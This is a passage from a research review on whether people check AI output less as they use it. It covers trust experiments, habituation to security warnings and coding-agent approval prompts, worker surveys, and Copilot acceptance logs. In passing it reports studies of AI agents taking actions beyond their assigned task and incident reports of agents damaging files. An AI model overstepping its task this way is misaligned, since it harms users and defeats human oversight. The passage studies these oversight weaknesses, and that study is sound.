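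Early in the session, participants often redid calculations by hand and inspected intermediate results. In the second half, they checked less and accepted answers that looked plausible. They used language models every day and had said beforehand that they usually verify the output. The study is therefore closer to professional work than the others, and its participants showed the pattern that worries people about experienced users.

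But the evidence is thin, because the finding comes from observing 13 people, and He and colleagues give no count of checks at different times. They attribute the change to fatigue and to participants rushing to finish. The trust ratings they report don't show that growing trust was the cause. They say trust rose from 3.62 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale, but the first number measures trust in the accuracy of AI-generated information in general, while the second measures trust in two features that merged or split steps of a plan. Participants could have given both ratings without any change in their trust.

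### Evidence that reliance starts high

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied how reliance changes over repeated conversations. In four experiments with 123, 128, 420 and 386 participants, people first answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually an AI, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. Depending on the group, the advisor was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

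In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after every conversation. In the last conversation, 95% switched if the assistant had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, which gave no such feedback, the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%, so an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had always been right.

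The third experiment confirmed this by randomly assigning people to receive feedback or not. It also made persuasion harder by using a last question that the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence. With feedback, 67% of participants gave up their correct answer when the assistant had always been right before, compared with 21% when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

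These results challenge the idea that each good answer makes people rely on a tool a little more. In the second experiment, when participants got no feedback, their reliance showed no systematic change from one conversation to the next, whether the assistant was right or wrong. Jones and colleagues conclude that reliance starts high and falls when people learn of errors. The life-support experiment is consistent with this. Students were no more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis after twenty correct ones than after five, but a single failure had a clear effect.

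Agreement did rise in some cases. When people in the first experiment received feedback, their agreement with the always-correct assistant rose from 80% in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth. In the third experiment, one group without feedback went from 65% to 100% over the first four conversations, but the 100% figure came from only 18 cases. The fourth experiment's planned comparison found no significant increase, but a further analysis that matched the conversations more closely found a rise from 74% to 90% for an AI with a perfect record. When people get feedback, agreeing more with an assistant that is always right is good calibration.

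The study is also less relevant to checking than its results on reliance might suggest. Participants weren't allowed to look anything up, so they could check answers only by thinking about the question and challenging the assistant. The average conversation in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes, and an experiment can't show a decline in checking if participants hardly check to begin with.

Many participants in such studies have also used chatbots before the first conversation. Their high initial reliance could be the result of hundreds of earlier answers, or they could equally have felt that way about chatbots from the first day they used one. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations, which have opposite implications for whether experience reduces checking.

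### What an hour can show about months

| Experiment | Exposure to the tool | Measure | Change with repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manzey and colleagues, first | 2 hours, 18 correct diagnoses | Readings opened | Fewer useful ones, necessary ones steady |
| Manzey and colleagues, second | Up to 2 hours, 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row | Readings opened, wrong diagnoses accepted | No significant change |
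| Møller and colleagues | About 20 minutes, 9 questions | Use of videos and assistant | Less watching, more answers from AI alone |
| He and colleagues | 70 to 171 minutes, 8 tasks | Observation | Less checking in the second half |
| Jones and colleagues | 5 short conversations | Switches to the assistant's answer | No consistent increase |

Experiments of this length are useful for studying what happens when a tool fails, because the researchers know which answers are wrong and can give every participant the same ones. They are less suited to studying the effects of long use. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that effects that take months or years to develop at work had to appear within hours in their laboratory, and that they can't tell how this affected the results.

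The number of repetitions could matter a great deal. A user who starts with the Beta(1,9) belief described earlier expects one output in ten to be wrong. After twenty correct answers, the user still expects an error rate of 3.3%, and after three hundred, 0.3%. If checking is quick or the stakes are high, the user might stop only after the longer run. Finding no effect after twenty diagnoses therefore doesn't rule one out after several hundred.

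Laboratory conditions can also make people check more than they would at work. Participants know that someone is recording what they do, and the students in the life-support simulation had clear instructions to verify every diagnosis. Alex's colleagues are waiting for his figures, and none of them watches how he produces them.

Other conditions reduce checking. Online participants may want to finish quickly, and a wrong answer about the Louvre robbery does them no harm. They also get tired from doing eight difficult tasks in a row, whereas an analyst who consults an assistant a few times a day may not.

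In all the experiments in the table, each person used the tool on only one day. Bringing people back on another day would help to separate fatigue from a lasting change. If checking falls during an afternoon but recovers by the next morning, tiredness is the likely cause. Tiredness within a session can't explain a pattern in which people start each week by checking less than they did the week before.

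## How repeated approval prompts lose attention

Studies of security warnings have followed people for up to three weeks, long enough to distinguish a lasting change from temporary fatigue. The warnings are pop-up boxes that ask someone to allow something that may be risky. Similarly, coding agents often ask the user for permission before running a command or changing a file, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Nearly all the requests are harmless, and approving one lets the work continue.

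### From reading a prompt to clicking through it

Suppose Alex's assistant starts asking permission before it runs each command. The first time, Alex reads the command, works out what it would do and approves it, and nothing bad happens. According to the theory of habituation in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), he now has a mental model of the prompt and unconsciously compares the next prompt with it. If they look alike, he pays less attention to the new prompt and relies on his memory of the old one. Each match strengthens the model. Eventually he recognises the prompt by its shape and approves it before reading the command, which is the only part that changes.

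Habituation explains why Alex stops taking in the prompt, but not why he clicks "approve". The click is a habit, a learned action that a cue triggers because the action has repeatedly led to a reward. Here, the cue is the prompt and the reward is that the agent goes back to work. Vance and colleagues describe habituation as a simpler, involuntary kind of learning that requires neither an action nor a reward.

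Fatigue also differs from habituation, because a tired person responds less to everything, while a habituated person still responds to something new. Writers on coding agents often use "approval fatigue" for any of these, and for a deliberate decision to stop reading.

| | What happens | After a night's rest | If the prompt looks different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The person takes in less of the prompt | Attention partly recovers | Attention returns |
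| Habit | The prompt sets off a learned click | The habit remains | The cue may no longer work |
| Fatigue | The person responds less to everything | Attention recovers | Attention stays low |

Habituation and habit are hard to separate by watching what people do. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón found in 2007 that when a security warning's buttons changed places at random, people ignored the warning less often in risky situations. They attributed this to reduced habituation, but moving the buttons would also disrupt a habit of clicking in one spot.

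### Five days in a brain scanner

Brain imaging can show a weaker response to a repeated warning even when the person doesn't do anything. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further with later showings.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues extended this to a working week. Fifteen people each lay in a scanner at the same time of day on five consecutive days and rated the severity of warnings while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They saw each of 40 warnings four times a day, for three seconds each time. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the rest varied in colour, symbol or movement. The researchers also showed 20 new images of ordinary software each day to distinguish habituation from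 tiredness.

The average number of fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, the number fell by about 0.25 with each repetition, or 0.76 over four showings. It rose by 0.37 overnight, about half of that loss. People therefore began most days looking less than at the start of the day before, so tiredness wasn't the only cause of the decline.

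Participants in this experiment could reasonably look less at each warning, because they had already read it and its wording never changed. Skimming an approval prompt is riskier, because the same box can contain a different command each time.

### Three weeks of app permissions

The second experiment by Vance and colleagues tested what happens when the content does change. For three weeks, 102 students visited an app store on their own phones every weekday, installed three apps and ranked them. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students to reject any app that requested permission to delete their photos, charge their credit card, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on these rules before they started. On average, they saw fewer than five permission lists a day, and about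 a third contained a forbidden request.

Among students whose permission lists always looked the same, the share of forbidden requests they refused fell from 87% to 55%. This is some of the clearest evidence that people can let more bad requests through as they see more of them, because the researchers knew which requests were bad, followed the same people for weeks and recorded what they did.

The students may also have learned that the requests were harmless, since the apps were safe and nothing happened to anyone's photos, but that can't be the whole explanation. For a second group, the store kept changing the appearance of the list, and their refusals fell only from 87% to 76%. Both groups had the same experience of the apps, so the difference must come from how the lists looked. At the end, the students still rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.03 out of 7, compared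 with 1.97 for the harmless ones, even though many of them had been approving the forbidden ones.

The odds that a student would refuse a forbidden request were about 2.2 times higher after a day or more without seeing the lists, but this recovery wasn't enough to stop the decline over three weeks.

### Ignoring a warning on first sight

People can also become habituated to a warning they have never seen. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) describes an online experiment in which 600 people sorted pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. After each picture, they had to click through a box showing their score. One of several security warnings, or an unrelated image, later appeared in place of the box. Some participants saw it after their first picture, others after 14 of the routine boxes.

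One of the warnings was a request for the user's location that closely resembled the routine box. About 25% of participants who saw it at the start allowed it, compared with 46% of those who had already dismissed 14 boxes. There was no such increase for two warnings that looked quite different from the box. People reacted to the unrelated image, a yellow duck, about as quickly after 14 boxes as at the start, which suggests that tiredness wasn't the cause. Vance, Eargle and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click.

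A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study on this effect. It argues that the effect may occur even when people can consciously tell a warning from a routine notification.

A person using a coding agent for the first time may therefore already tend to ignore its prompts, after years of dismissing similar boxes in other software. This makes new users a poor baseline for measuring how much attention people lose as they use a tool.

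### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

The largest test of this problem with a coding agent comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's own agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

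Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused it when it came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

This decline is what habituation predicts, but about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early, so a long run of prompts in that session can't explain most of the failures. The testers may already have been used to approval prompts, or they may not have cared what happened in a test environment with none of their own work in it. A developer whose own files are at risk has more reason to read each prompt.

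The figures of 17% and 5% also come from different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group, or whether the timing of the command was random. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been approving everything quickly from the start, which would lower the later figure even if nobody's attention had changed. If attention did fall, the study can't show whether it recovered by the next day, as it partly did in the experiments with security warnings.

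Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the figures while announcing that automated approval would become the default on several of its plans, and the case for that change is stronger if people are bad at catching dangerous commands.

### When people do refuse

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). In one part, 34 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of emails, appointments and travel, allowing or denying each of its 18 actions. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the agent's task and allowed 94.1% of those the task required. They spent 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action.

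Several differences could explain the better result. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond the task, so participants regularly had a reason to say no. The small number of prompts probably explains less, because in the Batman experiment 14 routine boxes were enough to make people less careful with a similar-looking warning.

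A prompt's wording may matter a great deal, because someone can read a command carefully and still not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports about AI agents and finds that 31 involved uninformative prompts. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Unclear commands may explain some approvals in everyday use, but are less likely to explain the results of Anthropic's experiment if its commands were as clearly dangerous as the company says.

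### What approval rates in everyday use show

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate doesn't show that they have stopped reading the prompts, because if 99 out of 100 commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they are willing to disagree with the agent. They reject the smaller approval prompts less often, which is consistent with habituation. But a plan also gives users more to object to. They may reject a safe plan because they want a different design, and a request to list the files in a folder rarely raises that kind of objection.

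Users refuse 3% of all prompts, and most prompts are probably harmless. The testers who had already seen 50 prompts refused about 5% of clearly dangerous ones. These are different groups of people, but the small gap suggests that a dangerous command barely stood out to the testers late in a session.

Reading approval prompts can be worth the time even if few are dangerous. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, reading a prompt takes three seconds, and a reader would recognise 80% of the dangerous ones. Reading every prompt then saves time on average if a dangerous command would waste more than about an hour. The time wasted could range from none, if the command deletes a temporary file, to far more than an hour, if it deletes a company's database.

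Many users have reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves certain commands automatically. 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or told the agent not to ask again about a kind of command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off. Automatic approval was involved in 80 of the incidents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Some of the users in those incidents had knowingly accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. This is a deliberate choice, unlike habituation. Whether people make it more often as they gain experience with a tool is a separate question.

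### Why developers say they stop reading

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About a third of those 107 said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher.

The interviews suggest several causes. One developer worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests, which sounds like habituation. Another called reading and approving each request "exhausting", which is closer to fatigue. A third complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster, and a fourth often approved requests without much thought when rushing. Some developers also watched an agent less closely after it had worked reliably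 several times, which may be good calibration.

Because these causes lead to the same click, Salerno and colleagues warn against designing agents that treat repeated approvals as evidence of what a user wants. Someone who has approved 40 file deletions may be happy for the agent to delete files, or may not have noticed that the last 20 were deletions.

Developers also say they check selectively. In the survey, 76.6% said they check a request more closely if it would write or delete something or give the agent greater privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. If people did this reliably, many more than 13.6% of Anthropic's testers should have noticed a clearly dangerous command. The testers may have behaved differently from developers at work. But people also can't easily report how often they miss something, because they remember little about a prompt they approved without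 reading.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Someone who clicks through prompts may still review carefully in other ways. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, half of whom used coding agents daily. The developers reported how thoroughly they reviewed agent-written code, and how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review, including running destructive commands, reading secret files and accessing the internet.

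Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance. Careful code review is therefore a poor predictor of whether a developer reads approval prompts.

This matters because an agent can do harm that never appears in the code, such as deleting data or exposing a password while writing a program that passes review. Reviewing changes line by line was associated with closer attention to some actions, including destructive commands. This may be because a list of changes gives the developer something concrete to check.

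Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful with approvals. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported knowing of none. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The students in the app-store experiment also kept approving permissions that still worried them.

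Some of these developers may be checking in another way. In the same survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. Developers who do this may feel less need to examine each request. Approving without close review can also be sensible when an action is familiar or easy to undo.

The survey can't show that anyone's attention declined, because each developer answered it only once and the answers were self-reported. It also didn't cover whether developers had set up rules to approve certain actions automatically. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes, as a hypothesis for later research to test, that developers look at requests less closely as the number in a session grows.

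## What surveys say about confidence in AI and critical thinking

Much AI output, such as a chatbot's summary or formula, comes without an approval prompt, so users decide for themselves whether to check it. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers, whose jobs consist largely of handling information, about such decisions. Participants reported less critical thinking on tasks where they were more confident in the AI.

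Confidence in the AI could explain why experienced users might check less, but only if it makes people check less and grows as they use a tool for longer.

### Three examples from each worker

Lee and colleagues used Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to recruit people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each person described three real tasks, if possible one where they used AI to create something, one where they used it to find information and one where they used it to get advice. After removing unusable entries, the researchers had 936 examples, ranging from polishing an email to finding the laws that apply to a legal case.

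For each example, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they had thought critically. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. They reported thinking critically in 555 examples, or 59%.

Participants counted many activities as critical thinking, including rewriting a prompt and changing the tone of an email, so the 59% is not the share of outputs they verified. Of the 319 participants, 114 described comparing the output with other sources or with what they already knew, and 23 described checking the sources the AI had cited. The 59% also covers only the examples people chose to share. Before participants answered, the researchers showed them examples of critical thinking with AI, such as verifying a piece of code, which may have made them more likely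 to remember doing it or to claim that they had.

### From coefficients to chances

Lee and colleagues used a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates how each factor relates to the odds of a "yes" when the other factors stay the same. The model includes a separate baseline for each participant because one person's three answers are likely to resemble each other.

The odds are the probability of a "yes" divided by the probability of a "no", so a 60% chance of a "yes" means odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Each additional point on the scale multiplies the odds by e^b, where b is the coefficient. For confidence in the AI, b is −0.69 and e^−0.69 is 0.50, so each additional point halves the odds. A one-point increase would lower the odds from 1.5 to 0.75, which is a chance of 0.75/1.75, or about 43%. A two-point increase would lower the chance from 60% to 27%.

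| Factor | Increase | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | A 60% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI | One point | −0.69 | 0.50 | 43% |
| Confidence in doing the task oneself | One point | 0.26 | 1.30 | 66% |
| Confidence in evaluating the output | One point | 0.31 | 1.36 | 67% |
| Tendency to reflect on one's work | One standard deviation | 0.52 | 1.68 | 72% |
| General trust in AI | One standard deviation | −0.01 | 0.99 | 60% |

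The evidence of a link with critical thinking is much stronger for confidence in the AI (p < 0.001) than for confidence in oneself (p = 0.026) or in one's ability to evaluate the output (p = 0.046).

These relationships partly cancel out. If someone is one point more confident in all three respects, the coefficients add up to −0.12, and a 60% chance of thinking critically falls to 57%. Experienced users may become more confident in their own work as well as in the tool, so even if the same relationships held over time, six months of practice at the work and with the tool might hardly change how often they think critically.

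Lee and colleagues measured general trust in AI with six questions and found that it did not predict whether people thought critically. They suggest that the confidence ratings for each task may already capture the influence of general trust. According to their model, someone who generally trusts AI but doubts that it can do a particular calculation is about as likely to think critically as a general sceptic with the same doubts. A questionnaire about general trust in AI may therefore reveal little about whether someone checks a particular output.

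People with more general trust in AI tended to report larger reductions in the effort of critical thinking when using it. Participants compared the effort of six mental activities with and without AI, on a scale from much less to much more. For evaluating and checking quality, they reported less effort with AI in 55% of examples and more in 16%.

The "reductions in cognitive effort" in the paper's subtitle are relative to doing the same task without AI, not to how the person used AI a year earlier. They also don't necessarily mean that people checked less. Lee and colleagues note that AI may have made the same amount of thinking easier, and that some participants confused the effort of doing a task with the effort of thinking critically about it.

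### Reasons for not thinking critically

The reasons participants gave for not thinking critically resemble the terms in the rule that a check is worth doing when p × d × L > c.

| Reason | Participants who mentioned it | Corresponding term |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI and reliance on it | 83 of 319 (26%) | A low estimated chance of error, p |
| Difficulty inspecting the answer | 58 (18%) | A low chance of catching an error, d |
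| A trivial task | 55 (17%) | A small loss from an error, L |
| Lack of time | 44 (14%) | A high cost of checking, c |

A sales representative with a daily quota said they had little time to think about the result, because missing the quota could mean losing their job. Someone who used ChatGPT to write marketing campaigns left verification to another part of the team. Eleven participants similarly said that critical thinking wasn't part of their job. Leaving verification to colleagues works if they know that nobody has checked the text before them.

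High stakes, by contrast, encouraged critical thinking, with 116 participants citing the wish to avoid harmful outcomes as a reason. One of them double-checked documents for a pharmacists' professional review because a mistake could lead to suspension.

The counts come from participants' free-text answers, so the true numbers may be higher. People may also come up with a sensible reason afterwards for skipping a check they never considered. One participant, who had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound more professional, admitted, "I just never thought about it".

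Eighty-three people mentioned trust, which experience with a tool could directly increase, and some participants referred to good answers they had received before. But lack of time, a trivial task or an unfamiliar subject can stop people from checking a tool's output even on the first day they use it.

### Does confidence make people check less?

Lee and colleagues say their analysis does not establish causation. The simplest interpretation is that people who expect the AI to be right see less need to think about its answer. Several participants described their own behaviour this way.

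Checking could also affect confidence. Suppose Alex and a colleague each use the same assistant for 50 analyses, and one answer in ten is wrong. The colleague checks every answer and finds four of the five errors. Alex checks nothing and hears of no mistakes, so he has no reason to lower his opinion of the assistant. In a survey, Alex would probably report more confidence and less checking than his colleague, even if confidence had no effect on how much either of them checked. Participants in the study by Lee and colleagues rated their confidence after finishing the tasks, so what they had found by checking could have influenced their ratings.

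The task could also explain both answers. People may be confident that a chatbot can correct spelling, and rightly see little need to check the result. The regression controlled for whether the AI had created something, supplied information or given advice, but these categories are broad. Lee and colleagues did not measure how accurate the outputs were or how much an error would have mattered, so their results can't show whether people were complacent or sensibly saved their effort for harder tasks.

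The link between self-confidence and critical thinking is also hard to interpret. Skilled people may find checking AI output easier, or people who check a lot may become more confident in their skills. People who like to think of themselves as careful and competent may rate themselves highly on both.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving randomly chosen workers different information about a tool's error rate and recording what they check. Lijo ran a similar test on an AI reviewer, which looked up fewer figures when told that errors were rare. In the life-support simulation, however, students' trust in the diagnostic aid rose over twenty correct diagnoses while their checking stayed about the same. Higher confidence may therefore reduce checking in some settings but not in all.

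The study also can't show that anyone's checking declined, because it questioned each person only once, as did the survey of 203 developers about approval prompts. All participants used AI at least weekly, but the statistical models did not include how long they had done so. Lee and colleagues recommend following users over time.

### Trust and critical engagement in a larger survey

The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*). The employees among them said how often they engaged critically with AI at work, for example by verifying its output or considering its limitations.

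In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, employees with more trust in AI at work reported less critical engagement (a coefficient of −0.24). This may be compatible with the finding by Lee and colleagues that general trust made no difference. Gillespie and colleagues did not measure confidence in the AI for each task, so their measure of trust in AI at work could capture some of that confidence. Their measure of critical engagement also included how often employees thought about the ethics of using AI content and about whether they were using AI appropriately.

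AI literacy was the strongest predictor of both critical engagement (0.41) and how often employees used AI. One might expect the opposite if frequent users simply stopped thinking about the output. However, employees reported their own AI knowledge and critical engagement, and those who wanted to appear competent could have exaggerated both.

Of employees with AI training, 53% said they engaged critically most of the time or always, compared with 40% of those without it. But 63% of trained employees also reported complacent or inappropriate use, compared with 46% of untrained employees. This difference remained after Gillespie and colleagues accounted for how often people used AI, though frequent use may explain part of it by giving people more opportunities to misuse AI. The same person can do both, checking most outputs but sometimes relying on one without looking.

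### Where the figures on unchecked output come from

The same survey is the source of a widely repeated claim that two thirds of employees don't check AI output. Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews that most employees admit they don't fact-check AI results before using them at work. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* repeats the claim that 66% of employees rely on language model output without verifying its accuracy.

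Employees were asked how often they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating the information. Thirty-four percent answered never, 24% rarely, and 42% sometimes, often or very often. The 66% therefore includes everyone who had done it at all, even rarely. The original report's summary encourages the misreading by stating that two in three "report relying on AI output without evaluating" it.

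In answer to a separate question about how often they verified the accuracy of AI output before using it, 56% of employees said most of the time or always, 40% said rarely or sometimes, and 4% said never. If the same employees answered both questions, at least 22% of them said they usually verify AI output but have also relied on some without evaluating it. Employees may be less careful than both sets of answers suggest, because few people like to admit to careless work.

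A second common figure, that fewer than a third of users check AI output, comes from a survey of the general public by the consulting firm EY. The firm surveyed 15,060 people in 15 countries (*How a license to lead can transform human potential*, 2025). In a German presentation, EY (2025) reports that 31% of people worldwide agreed with a statement that translates as "I have to check AI results to ensure their accuracy and reliability".

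This statement is about whether people need to check, not whether they do. Someone who always checks out of habit might disagree with "have to", while someone who feels they should check but never does might agree. Some respondents may also have read it as a complaint about the work AI creates. In the next result in the presentation, 19% agreed with a statement of that kind, that AI output still needs a lot of editing.

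EY itself presented the answers as a claim about behaviour, in a German heading that states that less than a third of users worldwide check what AI produces for them. The Decoder's *Americans are among the least likely to review or edit AI-generated output* then reported that just 24% of Americans say they review AI-generated texts, images or translations. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* described the worldwide figure as the share of users who regularly verify AI content.

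Differences between countries also make it hard to treat agreement as a sign of distrust. India, China, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and South Korea had the five highest scores on EY's index of comfort with AI and the five highest rates of agreement that people have to check AI's results, between 38% and 42%. In France, which had the lowest comfort score, 23% agreed. People in those five countries may use AI for more work that needs checking, or they may be more inclined to agree with survey statements in general. In either case, the figures don't show whether a person checks less as they become more comfortable with AI.

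Both surveys took place about two years ago, and neither the 66% nor the 31% measures a change in anyone's checking.

### Does confidence grow with use?

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and staff at a German institute of technology, taken over about six months. The surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, so at least 15 people in the second round were new, and at least 13 had left by the third. The share of students rose from 43% in the first round to 61% in the other two. The researchers compared group results between rounds and ran no significance tests, so this is much weaker evidence than a study that measures the same people each time.

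| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI daily | 52% | 64% | 96% |
| Confident they can check answers to simple problems | 100% | 94% | 86% |
| Confident they can check answers to difficult problems | 86% | 91% | 68% |
| Confident they can check answers to complex problems | 65% | 73% | 59% |

Daily use rose sharply, and by the last round participants were less confident that they could check answers. But for difficult problems, the number who were confident fell from about 18 of 21 people in the first round to 15 of 22 in the last. This drop could easily be due to chance or to the change in who took part.

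Confidence in one's ability to check is also different from checking. In the data from Lee and colleagues, less confidence in evaluating an output went with less critical thinking, so the fall in confidence could mean that participants were thinking less critically. But they may have lost confidence because they had learned how hard AI errors are to spot, which might make them more careful.

Participants also solved the same four maths problems in each round, with or without ChatGPT. The hardest problem asked for the most profitable plan within certain limits. The share of participants who thought the solution to it was correct rose from 64% to 81% and then 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed near half, at 50%, 47% and 48%.

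This is only weak evidence of growing overconfidence. Hümmer and colleagues describe the question about correctness as one for people who had used ChatGPT on the problem, while the accuracy figures include other participants. The numbers are also very small, as the first percentage fits 7 of 11 people and the last fits 15 of 16.

The reported results are also inconsistent. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025) reports a gap of up to 80.8 percentage points between belief and accuracy in the third round. That figure depends on an accuracy of 13% on the hardest problem, and a summary table in the 2026 paper still lists that accuracy. However, the detailed results in the 2026 paper show 11 correct answers out of 23, or 48%, which reduces the gap to 46 points.

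By contrast, the survey by Gillespie and colleagues found that employees' average trust in AI at work fell slightly between 2022 and 2024, from 4.5 to 4.3, in the 17 countries with data for both years, even as more of them used it. In Japan, the share who trusted it fell from 43% to 27%. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that employees had encountered errors and adjusted their expectations. But few employees used AI at work in 2022, so many of that year's ratings came from people with little experience of it. The averages also don't show how trust changed among people who kept using the tools, or whether they checked AI output more as a result.

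Seeing errors doesn't always reduce trust. Among the 187 chatbot users in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 49% said false output had left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a significant one. Some seem to have lost trust only during the survey, when they saw an example of a false answer. One wrote that every answer they had ever received from AI now made them feel insecure.

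These surveys offer little direct evidence about experienced professionals. A later section covers a six-month survey of software engineers that is more relevant.

Some people are willing to stop checking an AI tool's output after only a short trial. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 students, researchers and professionals briefly tried an AI system for reviewing research literature, which requires the user to approve its work at several stages. Afterwards, 22 of them (35%) said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. They might behave differently with a real review, and some may have trusted the system because of their experience with other AI tools. But if the same 22 people had been surveyed only after a year with the system, their trust could easily have looked like the result of long use.

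## What rising acceptance rates for code suggestions show

Coding tools log what people do, often for months at a time, whereas surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. In 2023, GitHub used logs from Copilot, its coding assistant, to report that users accepted a growing share of suggestions over their first six months. Less checking would produce this trend, but so would improvements to the tool or users learning to use it better.

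### What the log records

While a programmer types, Copilot shows a suggestion in grey text. Pressing Tab accepts it, and pressing Escape or typing something different rejects it. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes the log as a list of the times at which Copilot showed a suggestion and the programmer accepted it, rejected it or browsed the alternatives. The acceptance rate comes from counting these events, but the log doesn't record whether the programmer read the suggestion.

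Programmers sometimes reject a suggestion without having judged it to be wrong. In the study by Mozannar and colleagues, programmers accepted only 7% of the suggestions that appeared while they were writing new code, but they accepted most of those they stopped to think about. They typed past many of the others. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) therefore uses a separate cancel rate, which counts only explicit cancellations, such as pressing Escape.

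A tool can raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions. If Copilot shows 100 suggestions and the user accepts 29, the rate is 29%. If an update hides 15 suggestions that the user would have ignored, the rate becomes 29 out of 85, or 34%, although the user has accepted the same code. Some companies already filter out suggestions that users are likely to ignore. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses logs from a technology company that had such a filter and proposes a more accurate replacement.

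### Code accepted first and read afterwards

Mozannar and colleagues studied what programmers do between logged events. They gave 21 programmers a short task to complete with the August 2022 version of Copilot. Each programmer then watched a recording of the session and labelled every segment with one of 12 activities.

Thinking about or verifying suggestions took the most time, at 22.4% of the average session. Writing new functionality took 14%, and testing or debugging took 11%. Programmers did some of the verification after accepting a suggestion. In 61 segments, they said they had accepted a suggestion without fully verifying it but planned to verify it later. Some wanted to read the code with its normal colour highlighting, which appears only after acceptance. Others were getting a function from Copilot one line at a time and wanted to see all of it before judging it.

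When programmers accepted a suggestion before verifying it, they verified the code immediately afterwards in 53% of cases. When Mozannar and colleagues included this later work, the average verification time for these suggestions rose from 3.3 to 15.2 seconds. Programmers later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had verified before accepting.

A programmer who gradually learns to accept suggestions first and read them afterwards will press Tab sooner and have a rising acceptance rate, even if they check as much as ever. Until they change the code, the log looks the same whether they went back to read a suggestion or forgot. Mozannar and colleagues warn that deferring checks inflates acceptance rates, and recommend measuring how many accepted suggestions are still in the code after, for example, ten minutes.

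GitHub could already do this before its 2023 report. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) defines a persistence rate, the share of accepted suggestions that remain unchanged after 30 seconds, two minutes, five minutes and ten minutes. A looser version also counts suggestions that remain mostly unchanged.

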